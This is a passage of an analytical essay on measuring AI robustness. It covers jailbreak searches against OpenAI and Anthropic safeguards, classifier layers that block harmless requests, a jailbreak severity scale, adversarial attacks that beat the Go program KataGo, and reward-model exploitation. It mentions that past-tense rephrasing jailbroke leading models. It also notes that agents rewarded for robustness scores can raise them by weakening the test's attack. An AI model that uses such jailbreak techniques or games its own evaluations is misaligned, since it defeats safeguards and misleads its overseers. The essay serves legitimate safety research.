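OpenAI's own automated search also fits the view that people find the strongest attacks. The search used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on Nvidia A100 chips. OpenAI tested the search's best universal jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, by counting the tasks the model solved despite the safeguards. This count needs no judge, because a task is either solved or not. With the jailbreak, the model solved 10.0% of the tasks at first and none after OpenAI improved the safeguards.

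With the safeguards switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. The jailbreak hardly weakened the model, so the safeguards must account for almost all of the drop. Within hours, human testers at the institute found jailbreaks that supported long tasks, although OpenAI gives no comparable percentage for them. Those hours don't include the testers' prior experience.

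The grey-box access partly addresses the worry that secret systems can't be tested. OpenAI gave similar access to four private testing organisations for more than a month. But the company chose these testers, whereas anyone with a computer can attack the models on RobustBench.

Even the term "universal jailbreak" means different things in these tests. For FAR.AI, it is a combination that works on at least 75% of the requests in a domain. OpenAI's private testers had to get prohibited answers to several examples. Xander Davies of the UK institute defines it as a way past the safeguards that lets someone carry out a harmful process requiring many exchanges with the model. Counts of universal jailbreaks from different groups therefore aren't directly comparable.

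### How long experts need

The institute also measures how many hours of expert work an attack takes. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models within six months. His team had still broken every system it tested, so the talk is evidence that attacks on some models take much longer and that the tested systems lack worst-case security.

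The effort a jailbreak takes depends on what the attacker wants and on the model. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Differences in capability explained only about 10% of the differences in resistance, so more capable models were not reliably harder to break. Davies concluded that the gains in resistance come from the engineering work companies put into safeguards.

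This work has made a real difference, but hours of expert time are a less stable measure than robust accuracy because they depend on who the experts are, what access they have and how well they know the system. They also measure only the time to the first success. After that, others can reuse a universal jailbreak with almost no effort until the developer blocks it.

### Classifiers and the requests they block

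Much of the recent protection comes from classifiers, separate models that screen a language model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic tested its version, Constitutional Classifiers, on 10,000 jailbreak prompts, and the success rate fell from 86% to 4.4% (Kumari, *Explained*, 2026). This average-case result on a fixed set of prompts is a large improvement, but about 440 of the prompts still worked, and an attacker may need only one.

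OpenAI uses layers of classifiers for GPT-5.6. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower monitor reasons about the answer and blocks it if the risk is too high. For the two larger models in the family, further classifiers track the model's internal activity while it writes and can pause the answer until a separate check finishes.

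On a deliberately difficult set of examples, this system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biological conversations but only 80.6% of the cyber ones, and cyber is where the UK institute kept finding universal jailbreaks. These percentages are again averages over a chosen set, so they don't show how the system would do against someone looking for its weakest point.

The classifiers inconvenience ordinary users when they block harmless requests. OpenAI estimates that its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. It admits that the safeguards hinder some legitimate users, and lets those users retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

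Anthropic describes the same trade-off for Claude Fable 5 in terms of a "safety margin". It blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for its earlier models. Much ordinary security work looks like an attack, so Anthropic blocks a large share of even the low-risk requests that could help with either defense or attack. It also expects to block penetration testing, in which professionals attack a system with its owner's permission, until it can better verify who is asking.

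Developers can sometimes make models refuse fewer harmless requests without giving up much protection. When OpenAI tested its models on biology requests without the classifiers, GPT-5.4 answered 69.6% of the harmless ones and GPT-5.6 Sol answered 98.9%. The share of the most dangerous requests that received safe responses fell only from 96.1% to 94.3%. This tradeoff looks far better than the one image classifiers get from robust training, though OpenAI measured it on a fixed set of prompts and not against an attacker who adapts to the model.

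### Grading the jailbreak

Companies also need to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, and a count or a success rate doesn't help much with that. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published the first version of a common scale for cyber jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores, each from 0 to 3:

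- Capability gain: how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can already do with other tools.
- Capability scope: how many different kinds of attack it works for.
- Ease of deployment: how easily someone who has the jailbreak can put it to use.
- Ease of discovery: how easily someone else could find it.

The scores combine into a rating from low to critical, with the most weight on capability gain. If a jailbreak only helps someone take a website offline, the capability gain may be zero, because criminals already sell that service. The Forum is collecting comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

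This scale measures how dangerous a known jailbreak is. Its deployment and discovery scores partly reflect how much effort an attack takes. None of the four scores measures worst-case security, because the scale can't be applied to a model with no known jailbreak.

Ratings on the scale also change over time, because they depend on how a jailbreak compares with the other tools available. Anthropic illustrated this in an earlier published draft of a similar scale with the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone knew about it would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would get the lowest rating today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. A jailbreak's rating can therefore fall without any improvement in the model's safeguards, whereas the CIFAR-10 networks of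 2018 and 2024 were tested against the same budget of 8/255.

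## How other exactly measured problems fared

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen slowly even though the problem is stated exactly. But the problem also has an adaptive adversary, who studies the finished system and looks for the input it handles worst. Either feature could affect the speed of progress, so it helps to compare CIFAR-10 with problems that have only one of them or neither.

| | No adaptive adversary | Adaptive adversary |
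|---|---|---|
| **Exact statement** | FrontierMath Tier 4: about 5% to 97.6% in 14 months. ARC-AGI-2: 3% to 95% in 16 months | CIFAR-10: 44% to 74% in six years. Go programs: newly trained attackers still beat them |
| **Vague statement** | Following instructions: large gains from 2022 onwards | Jailbreaks: more expensive to find, but experts still find them |

In both rows, the problems on the left improved quickly and those on the right slowly. This suggests that whether a problem has an adversary matters more than how precisely it is stated, but there are only four cells, and each needs a closer look.

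### Exact problems without an adversary

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, with answers that a computer can check. Tier 4 is its hardest level. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports a best score of about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026.

The two scores come from different sets of problems, because Epoch replaced the original 50 with a corrected set of 43 in June 2026. That update dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, which shows that a benchmark can give exact scores and still contain errors. The errors can't explain most of the rise, though, because a perfect solver would have scored 58% on the original Tier 4 set even if 42% of its problems had been impossible to get right.

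ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. The best models scored about 3% in May 2025, and OpenAI reports 95% for GPT-6 Astra.

Both scores are averages over problems fixed in advance, so nobody gets to study GPT-6 Astra and then write the mathematics problem it is most likely to get wrong. A benchmark that allowed this would have an adaptive adversary, and the score would probably be much lower. Researchers have made almost exactly that comparison in Go, measuring the same program with and without an adaptive adversary.

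### Go programs that amateurs can beat

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, is far better than any human in ordinary play. It combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query its network on any position, but had no access to the weights or gradients. It won 97% of its games against KataGo, although human amateurs can beat it. It got KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring. KataGo didn't respond to the threat until it was too late to save the ring.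 People can learn to use this "cyclic" attack themselves.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to fix the weakness. They expected Go to be a favourable case because the attacker can make only legal moves, and a program can resist attack without playing worse in ordinary games. Go also has no counterpart to the invalid images in CIFAR-10, since the rules settle who won.

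As a first defence, KataGo's developers began in December 2022 to start a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions that people had set up to show the cyclic attack. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers against it.

The second defence alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the older design was causing the vulnerability.

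| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
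| After nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's summary of the same research. KataGo's December 2023 version is already superhuman at 64 visits, so none of these wins depended on limiting it to weak play.

The nine-round program shows how misleading a test against known attacks can be. With enough search, it lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the attackers it had trained against. A separately trained attacker that had never played any of the intermediate versions used less than 5% as much computation as the defended program, yet won 81% of games when the program searched with 512 visits. The attacker won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the training did help. Attacks required more computation and often failed against deeper search.

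Most of the new attacks were variations on the old one, with a ring of a different shape or a different group inside it. A person who understands the trick finds them all about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo doesn't, and its developer explained why in a comment on *Beyond the Board*. Rings can differ in size, the space they enclose, how their stones connect and which group is closer to capture, and these differences combine into an enormous number of situations. KataGo learns mainly by playing itself, and rings seldom arise in those games, so it has little data on any of these situations, and an attacker needs to find only one that it misjudges.

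The gift attack exploits a different weakness, KataGo's handling of the rule against repeating an earlier board position. KataGo gives away two stones as if it could capture one back, but the rule forbids the recapture. The rule almost never affects the best move, and the developer found that changing the rule did not change the network's predictions in these positions. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, so extra search corrects it more easily than the mistake in the cyclic attack.

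"Robust" is harder to define in Go than on CIFAR-10, even though the result of each game is exact. Tseng and colleagues use three definitions. A robust program shouldn't make losing blunders that a human would avoid, an attacker should need a lot of computation to learn to beat it, and extra search during a game should let it overcome its weaknesses. None of the defended programs met the first definition. The other two are matters of degree, like the effort needed to jailbreak a model.

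I know of no later experiment that closes the gap, and the more recent news from Go is about ordinary play or is anecdotal. 

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one with a two-stone head start. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) describes patient territorial play in the deciding game and mentions no cyclic trick. A month later, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported that the former world champion Ke Jie had said on a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by playing deliberately messy, foolish-looking moves. His description resembles the published attacks, but it is a claim rather than a test result.

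Some explanations for the slow progress on CIFAR-10 don't apply to Go, which makes them less convincing as general explanations. Robust play exists in Go because a finite game has a best strategy, even if nobody can compute it. KataGo's failures therefore can't be due to an impossible target or mislabelled test cases. KataGo was also vulnerable despite its general skill. However, Go has had far less defensive research than image classification, and three failed defences are weak evidence about what a larger effort could achieve.

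### Repaired weaknesses and lasting defences

The same sequence of repair and new attack has appeared in quantum error correction. Quantum computers make frequent errors, and a decoder is a program that infers those errors from measurements. In *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an automated attacker made a neural-network decoder fail in 91.2% of attempts. Adversarial training cut that attacker's success rate to 16.2%. A new attacker, trained from scratch against the repaired decoder, then found a different weak spot that accounted for most of its successes.

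Cryptography shows that lasting success is possible against an adversary. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* points out that codebreakers kept defeating new ciphers for decades. The Data Encryption Standard, which dates from 1975, had been broken by 1999, largely because its keys were too short. Its successor, adopted in 2001, has had heavy scrutiny since, and experts still believe it is secure in practice.

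But a cipher's designer can choose any function that is hard to reverse, and the legitimate user holds a secret key. An image classifier, by contrast, has to reproduce human judgements about cats and trucks, and a white-box attacker sees everything the defender has. So cryptography's success is a reason not to give up on exact adversarial problems in general, but not a strong reason to expect similar success with image classifiers.

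### A vague goal that improved quickly

Early large language models often continued a user's text instead of doing what the user asked. Nobody had an exact definition of "following instructions", so OpenAI collected examples and human judgements. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had people rank several answers to the same request, trained a reward model to predict the rankings, and then trained the language model to get high rewards. People preferred answers from the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

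Rapid progress thus required a measurement, and the rankings were a rough one, but it didn't require an exact statement of the goal. This case is better evidence that a rough measurement can be useful than that measurement is unnecessary.

A language model trained against a reward model is also a kind of adversary, because training searches for outputs that the reward model rates highly. According to FAR.AI, reward models still give some gibberish high ratings. Developers limit the damage by penalising the language model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. This works partly because it stops the search before it reaches the reward model's worst mistakes.

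Machine unlearning, or removing the influence of particular training data from a model, has changed from an exact problem to a vague one. According to Rando and colleagues, the original goal was a model indistinguishable from one never trained on a given example, and exact solutions exist. One is to train separate models on separate portions of the data and, to remove an example, retrain only the model whose portion contained it. With language models, the goal became to remove whole subjects, such as dangerous knowledge about biological weapons, while keeping ordinary biology. Success is now hard to define, and models that seem to have lost knowledge may still contain it.

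That history fits the belief that precision helps. But besides lacking an exact definition, the newer problem involves much larger models and attackers who can retrain them.

### What else differs between the cases

Commercial demand is an obvious difference. Companies make money from models that can do mathematics and follow instructions, but hardly anyone would pay for a robust classifier of 32 by 32 pixel photographs. FAR.AI wrote in 2023 that attacks on AI were mostly not costing people large sums, and expected spending on robustness to rise once they did. Companies do pay for safeguards against jailbreaks, and these have made attacks considerably harder.

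FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-2 also benefited from work that had little to do with either benchmark, because a better general model tends to score higher on both. Robust classifiers have gained from better image generators, which supplied better training images, but they have had no comparable boost from general progress. Counting papers on adversarial examples is therefore a poor way to compare the total effort on these problems, since the money spent on general-purpose models was in effect also spent on FrontierMath.

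Comparisons within a single system avoid much of this difficulty. KataGo is superhuman against ordinary players but can be beaten by a trained attacker under the same rules. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier gets 99.5% of unaltered images right, while the best robust score on the leaderboard is under 74%. The task and the precision of its statement are the same in each comparison, which suggests that the adversary accounts for a large part of the difficulty. The amount of effort differs, however, because many more people have tried to improve ordinary performance than robustness.

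The choice of cases is also a problem, because everyone already knows how they turned out. FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-2 are in the table because models solved them quickly. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, was stated exactly in 1859 and has no human adversary, but nobody has proved it. Adding it to the same cell would make exact problems without an adversary look very slow to solve.

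Benchmark designers also tend to choose questions whose answers somebody already knows. The people who set the FrontierMath problems had solutions to them, whereas nobody had a fully robust CIFAR-10 classifier when the robustness benchmark began. The table is therefore more useful for suggesting explanations than for measuring how much an adversary or a precise problem statement slows progress.

### Smaller problems, or different ones

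Researchers who accept much of this history still disagree about what to do next. Rando and colleagues favour small, precisely defined problems for scientific work, but admit that these may stay hard too, as the pixel problem has. They also want each paper to state whether it aims for scientific understanding or practical security.

Schwinn and colleagues propose testing a single, easily recognised kind of bad output, such as slurs, instead of combining toxicity, copyright and dangerous knowledge in one score. A simple program can detect a slur, so the test needs no AI judge. They also want companies to offer researchers unchanging versions of their models for guaranteed periods, so that others can repeat a result.

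Another proposal is to train a language model to keep a key secret unless the user enters a hidden phrase. If an unlimited attack on an image classifier fails, the test must be faulty. But even unlimited automated attacks on language models often fail, and nobody knows whether the model is robust or the attack is weak. The hidden phrase would guarantee that a successful input exists, so any failure would mean the attack was too weak.

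If the proposal's hidden phrase is long and random, finding it may be as hopeless as guessing a good password, and an attack's failure would then be little evidence about whether it can find ordinary jailbreaks. Schwinn and colleagues also concede that simplified problems can create a false sense of security. People discovered that rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense jailbroke most leading models, a weakness that automated attacks had missed and that researchers studying only hidden keys might never have looked for.

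In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini urged alignment researchers to make sure the adversarial example problem isn't part of the problem they choose, warning, "if it is, you're going to lose". The warning applies even without a human attacker, because any plan that needs a worst-case guarantee faces the same unsolved problem.

Carlini also co-wrote the paper that recommends small exact problems. The two pieces of advice are compatible, because one is for people studying attacks and the other is for people whose plans would fail if a model could be attacked. He allowed that text might be easier to defend than images, because an attacker has far fewer choices with text than with a million continuous pixel values. He worried more that nobody would be able to tell whether a defence for text worked.

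He said there were many ways to avoid the problem but didn't describe any. FAR.AI had suggested several in 2023, under the name "fault-tolerant alignment". These approaches are meant to limit what happens when a model that trains or checks a powerful system fails, on the assumption that such models will remain vulnerable.

One method is to limit how hard the main system searches for a high reward. A developer can train a model to imitate people, draw several answers from it and keep the one the reward model rates highest. Suppose the imitating model produces an answer that the reward model wrongly rates highly once in a million tries. Choosing the best of 16 answers raises the chance of getting that answer to at most 16 in a million, because it has to be among the 16. Unrestricted training on the reward could make the model give that answer every time. However, drawing a few samples improves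 the answers only a little, and drawing many takes too much computation.

A second method is to regularly return the main system to an earlier version and retrain it with the latest reward model. An attack can then fool the reward model once, as long as the same attack doesn't fool it again. The Go results offer some support, since Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a fixed attack took few resources. The risk is that the retrained system may find a new attack, as the Go attackers did.

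FAR.AI also suggests using several different kinds of models to check the main system, and preventing the main system from querying them. An attack on one model often works on another, so adding checkers helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent. These are proposals, not experimental results. Their main attraction is that they don't require a solution to a problem that remains open after more than a decade of work.

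### AI agents as attackers and researchers

Exact scores are especially convenient for AI agents that do research, because an agent can try thousands of ideas without waiting for a person to judge each one. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench* to measure whether language models could break published image defences without help. Their agent broke 75% of a set of simplified defences, written like homework exercises, but only 13% of the real ones. With a stronger model, it broke 54% of the simplified defences and 21% of the real ones. Models have improved greatly since early 2025, so these rates are weak evidence of what current agents can do.

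Agents that could reliably break defences would relieve the shortage of specialists who can test them properly. They could also speed up training. In the nine-round Go experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, and Tseng and colleagues suggest that faster attack methods would let a program train against many more attacks. FAR.AI's writers expected automated research to help attackers as well, so the balance between attackers and defenders might not change.

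Defences designed by agents raise the same doubts as those designed by humans. An agent rewarded for a higher robustness score can raise it by making the model harder to fool or by making the test's attack less effective. Running more experiments against the same fixed test gives the agent more chances to make the attack less effective by accident.

The same concern applies when agents try to reduce other failures, such as deceptive answers or attempts to exploit a reward. A lower failure rate on a fixed set of prompts is an average-case gain. To find out whether that gain survives an adaptive test, researchers need to freeze the repaired model and give it to an attacker, human or automated, who took no part in the repair and has time to study the model. They should also report how much effort the attacker used. In Go, the nine-round program passed the test against its own training opponents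 but failed against an outsider.
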